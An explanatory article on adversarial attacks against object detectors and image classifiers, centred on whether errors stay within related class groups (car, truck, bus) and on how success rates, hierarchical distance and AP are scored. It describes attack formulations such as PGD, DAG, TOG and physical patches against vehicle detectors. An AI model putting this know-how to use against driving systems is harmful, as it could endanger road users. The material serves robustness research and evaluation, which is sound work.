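# Adversarial attacks on object detectors that follow the grouping of related classes

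## What does it mean for an attack on an object detector to follow class structure?

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as car, bus or person and a confidence score. Automated vehicles, traffic cameras and surveillance systems use detectors to find what is around them. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the image, or the scene in front of the camera, so that the detector misses an object, reports one that is not there, or mislabels a real one.

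An attack on an object detector follows class structure when its designer uses class groups to choose which objects to attack or which labels those objects end up with. A class group is a set of related labels, such as the road vehicles car, bus and truck (some papers call it a superclass or a coarse class). Labelling a car as a truck is a within-group error, because both are vehicles. Labelling it as a person is a cross-group error, which is further from the correct label. If the car receives no detection above the threshold under any label, it has vanished. Attack papers commonly count all three outcomes the same way, and few published attacks on detectors follow class structure.

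### What a detector outputs

A detector first produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the image. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes each candidate by four numbers for its position and size, an objectness score between 0 and 1, and a vector with one score per class. Objectness estimates whether the box contains an object of any kind. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) uses 85 numbers per candidate: four for the box, one for objectness, and 80 for the classes of COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. For an input of 416 by 416 pixels, it produces 10,647 candidates, nearly all of them empty.

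In this family of detectors, each class score is the conditional probability of that class given that the box holds an object, as Redmon and Farhadi explained in *YOLO9000* (2016). Multiplying a class score by objectness therefore gives the confidence that the box holds an object of that class.

Some detectors have no separate objectness score and use class confidence instead, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. In Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design that is often attacked, one network proposes regions and a second classifies each region as one of the object classes or as "background". The detector discards a region when it assigns most of the probability to background.

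A confidence threshold then removes low-confidence candidates, and non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and discarding others that overlap it too much. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Newer detectors built on transformers, starting with DETR, learn to output one box per object and don't need non-maximum suppression.

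Detectors also differ in how they turn raw class scores into probabilities. A softmax makes the probabilities for one box sum to one, so an attack that lowers the probability of car must raise that of at least one other label. Independent sigmoids give each label its own yes-or-no probability, so an attack can lower car without raising anything else. Redmon and Farhadi dropped softmax in YOLOv3 because it assumes that every box has exactly one class, while some datasets have overlapping labels, such as Woman and Person.

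### Perturbations, patches and what the attacker knows

The most-studied attacks add a small perturbation to the pixels of the whole image. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) defines the general problem as finding the perturbation that maximises an attack objective while keeping its size, measured by some norm, at or below ε. Under the L∞ norm, ε limits the change to any single pixel value, while under the L2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Chow and colleagues used an L∞ bound of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale.

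The standard way to search inside that bound is projected gradient descent (PGD). It comes from work on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attack and defence as a single problem with an inner and an outer part. The inner part looks for the perturbation that raises a model's loss the most. The outer part looks for weights that keep the loss low even so, and this is adversarial training. For detectors, Chow and colleagues write one step of the attack in a form equivalent to

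xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y′)) ]

where xₜ is the image after t steps and y′ is the output the attacker wants, a list of boxes with labels. L measures how far the detector's output is from y′, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which each pixel value would increase that distance. The attack keeps only the sign, moves every pixel value by α the other way, and then applies Π, which pulls the result back inside the bound around the original image.

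The attacker's choice of L and y′ determines the kind of attack. If y′ is empty and L is only the objectness part of the loss, the attack tries to make all detections vanish. If y′ keeps the true boxes but replaces the label "car" with "truck", the attack tries to make the detector mislabel cars as trucks. To cause errors of any kind, the attacker sets y′ to the true output and increases the loss instead of decreasing it. Chow and colleagues call this family of attacks TOG. In their tests on Pascal VOC photographs, ten steps of the any-error version reduced a YOLOv3 detector's mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy score for detectors, from 83.43% to 0.56%.

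Results vary more in later tests. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the attack and ran it for ten steps on COCO with a slightly larger bound. YOLOv3's score fell by 60% relative to its clean score, and Faster R-CNN's fell by 56%. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues ran the mislabelling version for 50 steps against SSD, another one-pass detector, and its mAP on Pascal VOC fell from 78.7% to 1.2%. The datasets, norms and step counts all differ, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of the attack. Someone who has the weights of an undefended detector of this older type can still easily break it.

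A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only inside a confined region. The result is visible, and it can exist in the physical world as a sticker or a print. Physical attacks usually average the loss over many simulated changes of lighting and viewing angle, so that the pattern works in more than one photograph. Recent detectors are also vulnerable. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that a patch designed to hide people left RF-DETR, a current transformer-based model, with an average precision of 72.74%. With a defence added, the same detector scored 89.24% against the same patch.

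The gradient attacks above are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have them, so has to query the model or build the perturbation on a substitute and hope that it transfers. Nguyen and colleagues measured the difference with one attack, EBAD, on seven detectors. When attacker and victim used the same model, mAP fell by 8% (for DETR) to 43% (for a small YOLOv3) of its clean value. When the perturbation came from a different detector, the average fall was between 4% and 11%.

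In driving, a realistic attacker usually cannot alter the digital image. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending vehicle detectors, assumes the attacker can attach visible patterns to an object, project them onto it or place them near it, but cannot control individual pixels. It counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, misclassifies it or locates it badly. That definition is sensible for a general defence, but it does not distinguish a car classified as a truck, which is a related class, from a car classified as a person, which is not.

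### Two senses of "following the group"

"An attack on vehicles" can refer to the objects the attack targets or to the errors it causes. In the first sense, the group determines the targets, so one perturbation affects cars, buses and trucks alike, and ideally leaves detections of pedestrians and traffic lights unchanged. A pattern that suppresses detections of cars may have little effect on buses, so the attacker has to optimise it against all the vehicle classes together. Universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that work on many images, are the natural tool for this.

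On the output side, the group determines which label the attacked object receives. The attacker may want the detector to label a car as something outside the vehicle group, or as a chosen wrong class within it, and writes a loss function that rewards that outcome. In the PGD step, L includes the objects selected on the victim side, and y′ contains the labels chosen for them on the output side.

An attack can have either property without the other. A perturbation that makes a detector miss every vehicle class follows the group on the victim side but produces no wrong labels. One that causes only cars to be mislabeled, as trucks, follows it on the output side even though it leaves buses unaffected. An attack can also cause all vehicles to be misclassified with random labels. A high success rate on vehicles therefore doesn't show which wrong labels the detector assigned.

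Chow and colleagues came close to output-side control without using groups. For their mislabelling attack they chose two targets for each object, the wrong labels with the highest and lowest scores on the clean image. The highest-scoring wrong label was sometimes a related class. In one example on Faster R-CNN, the attack changed a dog's label to cat with the highest-scoring target and to aeroplane with the lowest. But in an example on SSD, the highest-scoring wrong label for a bicycle was horse and the lowest was bus. If bicycles count as vehicles, only the lowest-scoring target was in the same group. These two pictures from 2020 show that a detector's ranking of labels can disagree with a human grouping of them, but not how often it does.

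### One car, one box

In an invented example, a detector has five labels (car, truck, bus, person, and "other" for any other kind of object). It outputs softmax class scores and a separate objectness score. One candidate box sits on a car and has an objectness of 0.9. A perturbation changes the box's class scores but not its objectness.

| Label | Class score before | Confidence before | Class score after | Confidence after |
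|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.70 | 0.630 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| truck | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| bus | 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| person | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| other | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

The attack changes the box's label from car to truck, which usually counts as a success. The detector still outputs the box, with a truck score of 0.675, slightly higher than its car score before the attack. The three vehicle scores summed to 0.96 before the attack and 0.95 after it, so the attack makes almost no difference for any purpose that only requires detecting a vehicle.

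An attack can turn a car into a truck without targeting the truck class. Suppose the perturbation lowers only the raw score of car, until its probability is 0.10. Softmax then triples each remaining probability, so truck rises from 0.20 to 0.60 and the box is labeled a truck with confidence 0.54. With independent sigmoid scores, truck would stay at 0.20, for a confidence of 0.18. If the threshold is 0.25, the softmax detector makes a within-group error and the sigmoid detector misses the car. Real perturbations change all the raw scores at once, so this arithmetic shows a tendency and does not predict how any particular model will behave.

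Starting from the attacked scores in the table, with the threshold still at 0.25, one way to make the vehicle disappear from this box is to lower objectness from 0.9 to below 0.333. Even the truck label, with a class score of 0.75, then has a confidence below the threshold. Lowering objectness reduces the confidence of every label together, which is why vanishing attacks on detectors with an objectness score usually target it.

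The attacker can instead leave objectness at 0.9 and change the class scores. The truck score must then fall below 0.278 while the car and bus scores also stay below 0.278, so under softmax the person and other scores must add up to at least 0.167. If either of those two scores rises above 0.278, the detector reports the car as that label, which is a cross-group error. Otherwise, the box disappears. Whether the box can be removed this way depends on the threshold. Five scores that sum to one cannot all be below 0.20, so some label always keeps a confidence of at least 0.18, and with a threshold of 0.15 no change to the class scores alone could remove the box. With 80 labels, this lower bound is about 0.011 and hardly matters. It matters even less with a background label, since the attacker can move the probability there.

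The example so far has only one box, but a detector produces many candidates. Suppose a second box overlaps the first heavily and the perturbation barely affects it. Its objectness is 0.8 and its car score is 0.60, so its confidence as a car is 0.48. Before the attack, the first box was a car at 0.63, and non-maximum suppression discarded the second as a duplicate. After the attack, the first box is a truck at 0.675, and the outcome depends on the suppression rule. Class-aware suppression, the kind that Nguyen and colleagues describe, compares only boxes with the same label, so the detector keeps both boxes and reports a truck and a car on the same object. Class-agnostic suppression compares boxes regardless of label, so it keeps the truck and discards the car.

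The true label survives in one case and disappears in the other, even though the pixels and the network are identical. A mislabelling attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which suppression rule was used. An object is also harder to make vanish than the single-box arithmetic suggests, because of the second box. If the attack removes only the strongest candidate, the next strongest can take its place, so every overlapping candidate has to fall below the threshold.

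### The starting point: a random wrong label for every target

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the first attack to assign a wrong label to every target in a detector. When attacking Faster R-CNN, DAG chooses its targets from the many candidate regions that the first stage proposes. It keeps regions that overlap a real object and for which the detector already assigns some confidence to the object's true class, and it leaves background regions alone.

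Each target n has a true label lₙ and receives a false one, lₙ′. Writing f for the raw class scores before softmax, the attack minimises

L = Σₙ [ f(lₙ) − f(lₙ′) ]

which lowers the true class and raises the false one on all targets together. At every step DAG computes the gradient only over targets that the detector still classifies correctly, scales the result so that no pixel value moves by more than 0.5, and adds it to the image. It stops when no correctly classified target is left, or after 150 steps.

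The main obstacle was that perturbing the image makes the first stage propose new regions, which the second stage may still classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked far more regions than the detector normally keeps. They raised the first stage's overlap threshold for suppression from 0.70 to 0.90, so that it removed only near-duplicates, and the average number of proposals per image rose from around 300 to around 3,000. Almost any new region was then within a few pixels of one already attacked.

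On Pascal VOC, DAG reduced one Faster R-CNN model from 69.14% to 5.92% mAP and another, with a smaller backbone network and more training data, from 61.07% to 1.95%. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation, a control that keeps the amount of noise but destroys its pattern, left the first model at 68.68%, so the pattern caused the drop. The pattern was also specific to the network, since a perturbation computed on a detector with the smaller backbone reduced the first model only to 66.01%.

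DAG chooses a false label for every object without regard to how the classes are grouped. It uses a new random permutation of the classes for each image, so all the cars in one image are assigned the same wrong label. In Pascal VOC, which has a bus class but no truck class, a random draw would pair car with bus about one time in twenty, and otherwise with an class such as sofa, sheep or aeroplane. The results also don't show which labels the cars ended up with, because mAP measures how well the detector finds the right labels, not what replaces them. A score of 5.92% could occur whether nearly all the errors stay within a group or nearly all leave it.

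The attack is still effective. Chow and colleagues considered DAG directly applicable only to two-stage detectors, but Lébé and colleagues included it in their July 2026 tests of SSD, which has a single stage. On Pascal VOC, with an L2 bound of 3.0, the undefended detector fell from 78.7% to 0.0%. Their own version, which limits how much small input changes can alter the class scores, fell from 56.6% to 25.7%. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, with a bound of 1.0, the undefended SSD fell from 79.8% to 20.9% and the constrained one from 76.8% to 73.6%. The KITTI detectors had only three labels (car, cyclist and pedestrian), so neither could have mistaken a car for a bus, truck or other motor vehicle, however the attack chose its targets.

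## Which classes count as related, and how is an attack on a group scored?

The detectors trained on KITTI could not label a car as a truck, because they had no truck class. Other datasets divide vehicles differently, so the same change to the same photograph can cause a within-group error in one detector and no error in another.

### How four datasets divide vehicles

Unlike COCO's general photographs, the images in BDD100K, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset come from cameras mounted on cars.

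| Dataset | Vehicle labels for object boxes | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | car, truck, bus, motorcycle, bicycle, train, boat, aeroplane | all eight belong to a "vehicle" supercategory |
| BDD100K | car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle | each label has its own score |
| nuScenes | car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle | these benchmark labels come from a larger class tree |
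| Waymo Open Dataset | vehicle | one label covers cars, trucks and buses |

Waymo uses a single label for vehicles, which means a detector trained on its labels cannot confuse one type of vehicle with another. A successful attack on a vehicle must make the detector either assign it to a different group or miss it, so the flat and group success rates for vehicles are always equal.

COCO's vehicle supercategory includes boats and aeroplanes, so a car mislabelled as either counts as a within-group error, even though a boat is hardly more plausible on a road than a sofa. Researchers who use this supercategory as the group will therefore tend to report fewer cross-group errors than those who group only cars, buses and trucks.

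The nuScenes dataset is annotated with finer classes than its standard benchmark uses. The benchmark merges adult, child, construction worker and police officer into one pedestrian class, and ignores some rare classes such as stroller (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*). Labelling a child as an adult is therefore an error on the full label set but a correct detection on the benchmark.

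### What makes two classes related

One basis is appearance, as the model itself encodes it. The last layer of an image classifier holds one weight vector per class, which works as a template for that class. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, measured the visual similarity of classes i and j as the cosine of the angle between their templates:

Vis(i, j) = Wᵢ·Wⱼ / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖)

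Four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gave nearly the same similarities between classes, with an average variance of 0.0006. However, appearance can be a poor guide to how a car should respond to an object. CenterPoint, a detector that works on laser scans, handles pedestrians and traffic cones in the same part of its network because, as Ma and colleagues note, both are tall and thin. This is a sensible way to share features, but it would be a serious mistake for a car to treat a pedestrian as a cone.

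Classes can also be grouped by the meaning of their names. WordNet, a lexical database, arranges nouns in a hierarchy of kinds. The usual similarity score on it, Wu-Palmer, is twice the depth of two words' lowest common ancestor divided by the sum of the words' own depths. The results can be odd for traffic, because WordNet's hierarchy places car closer to boat than to bus. The lowest common ancestor of car and boat is "vehicle". WordNet lists bus as a kind of public transport, so its lowest common ancestor with car is "conveyance", one level above "vehicle".

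Ranking errors by their consequences for driving gives another ordering. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Making Better Mistakes* that a vehicle that mistakes a lamppost for a tree makes a smaller error than one that mistakes a person for a tree. In WordNet, however, a person is closer to a tree than a lamppost is, because people and trees are both organisms and a lamppost is an artefact. The consequences also depend on which class is mistaken for which. Mistaking a person for a tree could cause a collision, while mistaking a tree for a person could cause needless braking, but a class hierarchy gives both errors the same distance.

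These bases overlap more than the odd cases suggest. Bertinetto and colleagues trained classifiers to keep mistakes close to the true label in a biological class tree, then repeated the experiments with the tree's nodes shuffled. Mistakes were much further from the true label in the shuffled tree, probably because related species look alike. A group chosen purely for driving may therefore be hard for a model to learn if its members look nothing alike. Car, bus and truck are a reasonable group because they use the same lanes and share many visual features, regardless of where WordNet places bus.

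### Can language models supply the similarities?

To use WordNet, someone has to match every class name to the right entry by hand. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, tried replacing it with pretrained models. They encoded each class name with the text models BERT and TinyLLAMA, and with CLIP, which was trained on images and text together. They then measured the similarity of two classes by the cosine between their encodings. For each ImageNet class, they used the most and the least similar other class as targets in attacks that try to force a chosen label.

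The experiments used five attacks (FGSM, C&W, PGD, MIM and SPSA) on three image classifiers: MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2-B0 and ResNet50V2. The table gives the share of images that received the chosen label, averaged over the fifteen attack-classifier pairs.

| Source of similarity | Most similar target | Least similar target |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet (Wu-Palmer) | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% |
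| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% |
| TinyLLAMA | 45.9% | 39.9% |

Related labels were easier to reach whichever source defined relatedness. A good source should pick near targets that are easy to reach and far targets that are hard to reach. By that standard, WordNet and CLIP were about equally good at finding near relatives, but all three pretrained models were better than WordNet at finding distant ones. Filus and Cruz-Duarte attribute WordNet's weakness to many distant classes having exactly the same Wu-Palmer score, which makes the choice among them arbitrary.

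The averages combine attacks with very different results. PGD reached its target in 99% to 100% of cases, however distant the label was. On EfficientNetV2-B0, C&W, which looks for a very small perturbation, reached WordNet's nearest target in 30% of cases and its farthest in 4%. FGSM, which takes a single step, changed that classifier's label in about 90% of cases but reached the nearest target in 27% and the farthest in 2%. So the choice of target matters mainly for weak or tightly limited attacks. The experiment included no detectors, and it tested which labels are easy to reach, not which ones a vehicle can safely confuse.

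### Scoring 100 attacked cars

In an invented example, an attacker perturbs 100 frames, each showing one car that the detector had labelled correctly. After the attack, the detector labels the car as a car in 30 frames, a truck or bus in 25, a boat in 10 and a person in 15. It detects nothing in the remaining 20.

| Measure | Outcomes that count as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat success rate | truck or bus, boat, person, no detection | 70% |
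| Group success rate, with car, bus and truck as the group | boat, person, no detection | 45% |
| Group success rate, with all COCO vehicles as the group | person, no detection | 35% |
| Targeted success rate, with person as the target | person | 15% |

The flat rate would still be 70% if all 70 cars had become trucks. Mopuri and colleagues criticised flat rates for image classifiers for the same reason, noting that 12% of ImageNet's classes are dogs, so a changed label may mean only a different breed. Their alternative counts a change as a success only when the Wu-Palmer similarity of the old and new labels falls below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.7, but users can adapt it to the application. This measure is close to a group success rate, since the threshold determines which classes count as related.

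A group success rate leaves out errors within the group and counts a car labelled as a person the same as a car the detector misses. It also depends on which classes the group includes, and in this example ten boats account for the whole difference between 45% and 35%. Reporting the five raw counts would avoid this problem because readers could apply any grouping.

Published success rates for detectors are even harder to compare, because attacks define success differently. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. EBAD, a mislabelling attack, counts an image as a success when the chosen object receives the target label in a box with an overlap above 0.3. ASC, a vanishing attack, uses an overlap of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies with the detector. ShiftAttack,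 which displaces boxes, counts an object as a success when it has lost every correct box but still has a badly placed one with the right label. In the 100-frame example, the success rate under ShiftAttack's definition would be zero unless some of the boxes had also moved.

### Measuring how far the label moved

Hierarchical distance measures how far apart two classes are, rather than only whether they belong to the same group. The distance is the height at which the two classes meet in a tree. In a simple tree for the same example, car, bus and truck meet at "road vehicle" (height 1), road vehicles and boats meet at "vehicle" (height 2), and vehicles and people meet at "object" (height 3). The 50 mislabelled cars then have a total distance of 25 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 15 × 3 = 90, or an average of 1.8 per mistake.

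The 20 vanished cars have no predicted label and therefore no distance. The measure comes from image classifiers, which always return a label, so a detector needs an extra rule for objects it misses. If each vanished car is given a distance of 3, the average over all 70 failures is 2.14. Leaving these cars out would allow an attack to make hundreds of objects disappear without affecting its score.

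An average over mistakes can also fall even as the attack improves. Suppose a stronger attack makes the detector label 20 of the 30 surviving cars as trucks and changes nothing else. The flat success rate rises from 70% to 90% and the total distance from 90 to 110, but the average per mistake falls from 1.8 to 1.57. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found this effect in classifiers trained to make milder errors. Those models still made most of the same severe mistakes, along with additional mild ones that lowered the average.

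The effect appears in the results of Bertinetto and colleagues, who tested small classifiers on 608 ImageNet classes. With ordinary training, the model was wrong on 31.6% of images, and its mistakes had an average distance of 6.97. One hierarchy-aware method reduced that distance to 6.69 but was wrong on 41.5% of images. Averaged over all images, with correct answers counted as zero, the distance rose from 2.20 to 2.78. However, the average over all images follows the plain error rate so closely that it adds little information. These models are old, but the arithmetic is the same for any model. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) used the average over mistakes to score attacked images in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*.

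The shape of the tree also affects how to interpret a distance. Going up one level can put many more labels under the common ancestor (twice as many in a tree that always splits in two), so a distance of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a distance of 2. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) warns that a lopsided tree inflates the scores, and reports the total distance alongside the number of mistakes. For attacks on detectors, reporting both numbers and a count of objects the detector no longer finds would be more informative than any average.

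### Average precision on merged labels

Success rates cover only the attacked objects, not false boxes elsewhere in the image. Average precision (AP) covers both. To compute it, an evaluator ranks a class's detections by confidence and measures what fraction are correct as more of the real objects are found. To score a group, the evaluator can rename every car, bus and truck as "vehicle", in both the annotations and the detections, and compute AP on the merged label, so that confusing one class in the group with another does not lower the score.

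When classes are merged, good results on a common class can hide failure on a rare one. When Ma and colleagues retrained CenterPoint on all the nuScenes classes, it scored an AP of only 0.1 out of 100 on children. A merged pedestrian score hides this failure because most pedestrians in the data are adults. Similarly, an attack that affected only buses could barely lower a vehicle score based mostly on cars.

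*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) introduced hierarchical AP, a compromise that keeps the classes separate. At its middle setting, the evaluation ignores a truck detection that lands on a car instead of counting it as a false positive for truck, because the two classes are siblings in the class tree. The car still counts as missed unless a car detection matches it. If an attack made the detector label every car as a truck, hierarchical AP for cars would be zero, while AP on a merged vehicle label could remain perfect. Ma and colleagues recommend the measure as a diagnostic supplement to ordinary AP.

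In their February 2026 benchmark of digital attacks, Winter and colleagues trained seven detectors on COCO, tested them on Pascal VOC and reported two measures besides mAP. APloc is AP with all classes merged into one, so it ignores labels. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of all real objects for which the most confident box with an overlap above 0.5 has the correct label.

EBAD reduced YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0% from its clean value of 85.8%, but reduced APloc by only 19.5% from 79.6%. Many objects therefore still had a box with the wrong label, as expected from a mislabelling attack. Newer models may react differently. The same images reduced both measures by less than 4% on DINO, a transformer-based detector.

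The two measures do not completely separate the types of error. A vanished object has no correctly labelled box, so it lowers both CSR and APloc. False boxes lower APloc even when the detector still finds the real objects. OSFD, an attack that causes errors of any kind, reduced YOLOv3's APloc by 93.5% but its CSR by 70.2%. The detector still found and labelled about a quarter of all objects correctly, but its APloc was about 5%, so false boxes probably explain much of the drop in APloc.

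Neither measure can distinguish a car labelled truck from a car labelled person. In the 100-frame example, the detector still finds 30 cars under the correct label and 80 under any label, and both numbers would be the same if all 50 mislabelled cars had been labelled person. Merging only the labels car, bus and truck gives a third number, 55. This shows that 25 cars received a wrong label within the group, 25 received a label outside it, and the remaining 20 were not detected. Winter and colleagues' benchmark has the correct-label and any-label measures but no group-level one, which would need only a list of which labels to merge.

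### Frames or boxes

The example had a single car in each frame, so success per box and success per frame were the same. If a frame contains five cars and an attack mislabels four, the success rate per box is 80%. The success rate per frame is 100% if mislabeling one car is enough and 0% if all five must be mislabeled.

Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, scored the same attacks at both the image level and the instance level. They computed a separate universal perturbation against each of five COCO classes on Faster R-CNN. They used only images in which the detector had found at least one object of the class before the attack, so that objects it would have missed anyway didn't count as successes. The image-level score is the share of images in which the detector still finds something, and the instance-level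 score is the average number of detections left per image.

When Teli and Oh gave the attack more rounds of optimisation, person was the most resistant class and truck the least on both scores. Stop sign was the second most resistant on the image-level score but fourth on the instance-level score, behind person, car and traffic light. This is probably because the instance-level score is a raw count. Images often contain several cars or traffic lights but usually only one stop sign, so a few surviving cars outnumber a surviving sign. Dividing by the number of objects detected before the attack would remove that advantage. When Teli and Oh instead increased the size of the perturbation, the two scores ranked the classes identically.

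## Do ordinary attacks already keep their errors among related classes?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. If such attacks nearly always caused errors within a group, such as labeling a car as a truck or bus, success rates that ignore groups would greatly overstate the danger, and an attacker who wanted a cross-group error would need a different method. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Under attack, their errors stay within the true class's group far more often than they would by chance, but a strong attack on a normally trained classifier still pushes most images out of the group. For detectors, individual examples show both within-group and cross-group errors.

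### Why a related class is often the nearest

A linear classifier gives each class k the score fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ, where x lists the image's features, wₖ is the class's template and bₖ is a constant. The boundary between car and another class j runs through the points where their scores are equal. The Euclidean distance from an image to that boundary is

dⱼ = (f_car − fⱼ) / ‖w_car − wⱼ‖

The numerator is the gap between the two scores, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change in the features can close that gap.

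In an invented example, three features measure how strongly an image shows wheels, a cargo bed and legs. A picture of a car has the values (1, 0.2, 0).

| Class | Template | Constant | Score | Gap to car | Template difference | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | (4, 0, 0) | 0 | 4.0 | | | |
| truck | (4, 2, 0) | −1 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| person | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5 | 0.8 |

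Trucks also have wheels, so the truck score is already high. To reach the truck boundary, the attacker only has to raise the cargo-bed feature from 0.2 to 0.5. To reach the person boundary, the attacker has to lower the wheels feature by 0.64 and raise the legs feature by 0.48. An attack with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 can therefore produce the label "truck" but not "person".

The usual attack loss, cross-entropy, also pushes the image towards truck more than towards person. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability, and its gradient pushes the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability. In the example, truck has a probability of 0.35 and person about 0.012. Even after allowing for person's larger template difference, the push towards truck is 12 times as strong.

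But a similar class doesn't always have the nearest boundary. If the truck's constant were −3 instead of −1, its score would be 1.4, still the highest among the wrong classes, but its boundary would be 1.3 away, farther than the person boundary at 0.8. Similar templates keep a related class's score high, but they also mean the image must change more to close the remaining gap, because most changes raise or lower both classes' scores together.

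A large perturbation can also move the image into the related class and then past it into another class. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, so even features with a tiny gradient move by the full step. With the truck's constant back at −1, each step lowers the wheels feature and raises the other two.

| Change to each feature | Car score | Truck score | Person score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
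| 0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 | car |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | car |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | truck |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | person |

An attack that stops at the first wrong label ends with the label "truck", while one that continues to 0.8 ends with "person". Real networks aren't linear, so this example shows only that both outcomes are possible. A study's stopping rule can therefore affect how many within-group errors it finds.

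### Where the wrong labels fall

Several studies of classifiers found that errors from ordinary attacks tend to stay among related classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on cat pictures tend to produce the label dog, and that the two classes lie close together in the network's next-to-last layer. In *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (2019), the wrong labels shown for a ResNet50 classifier mostly came from the five classes nearest to the true one in feature space.

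Classes that are close in feature space are usually, but not always, close in meaning. Mopuri and colleagues describe two uncommon cases in which DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary, changed the label given by the classifier GoogLeNet to a class with a Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.35 or 0.46 to the original. In both cases, the old and new classes shared visual patterns despite their different meanings.

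The largest count comes from Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They ran PGD and C&W attacks on seven classifiers, from AlexNet to two vision transformers, and collected 289,244 attacked images that also fooled another model. About 71% of these received a label already among the five highest-scoring classes for the clean image. The table gives the share of errors that stayed within WordNet groups. The chance column is calculated from the group sizes, assuming every wrong label is equally likely.

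| True class's group | Classes in group | Errors staying in group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Vehicle | 66 | 56.2% | 6.5% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |

Dogs had the highest share of errors that stayed within their group, but an error on a dog can land in any of 129 other dog classes. Errors on motor vehicles stayed within their group at about 22 times the rate expected by chance, compared with roughly 7 times for dogs. Even so, slightly more than half of the errors on motor vehicles left the group.

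For motor vehicles, 79.3% of the wrong labels were among the model's top five classes for the clean image, so many of the likely alternatives to a motor vehicle label must lie outside its group. ImageNet has separate classes for car wheels and radiator grilles, which may explain some of these errors. A detector trained to find whole objects in traffic wouldn't have those classes, so the 47.2% figure can't be applied to it.

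In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) measured the same share on two sets of small pictures, using 20 steps of untargeted PGD with a bound of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has ten classes in two groups, and CIFAR-100 has twenty groups of five. On a normally trained classifier, 80.0% of the errors stayed in the group on CIFAR-10, where they put the chance level at 50%, and 36.8% did on CIFAR-100, where they put it at 5%. The CIFAR-10 figure is weak evidence about road vehicles, because that dataset's vehicle group includes ships and aeroplanes.

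The shares were similar for mistakes on clean images, at 84.5% and 33.7%. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues concluded that an untargeted attack is no more effective than an unperturbed image at causing cross-group errors, but this is true only of the proportion of mistakes that cross groups. If a classifier gets 20 of 100 clean images wrong and all 100 attacked ones, and 35% of the errors stay within the group each time, the number of cross-group errors rises from 13 to 65.

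### Standard attacks compared with attacks on the group

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, compared ordinary untargeted attacks with attacks designed to move the predicted label outside the image's group of classes. They used WideResNet classifiers on CIFAR-100 and 5,000 ImageNet images, and grouped the classes by visual similarity. All the attacks were PGD variants with 100 steps and a bound of 8/255. Superclass accuracy is the share of images whose predicted label lies in the correct group.

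| Dataset and training | Clean images | Standard attack | Best attack on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, normal | 87.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, normal | 81.7% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 76.5% | 43.1% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 64.2% | 26.1% | 21.5% |

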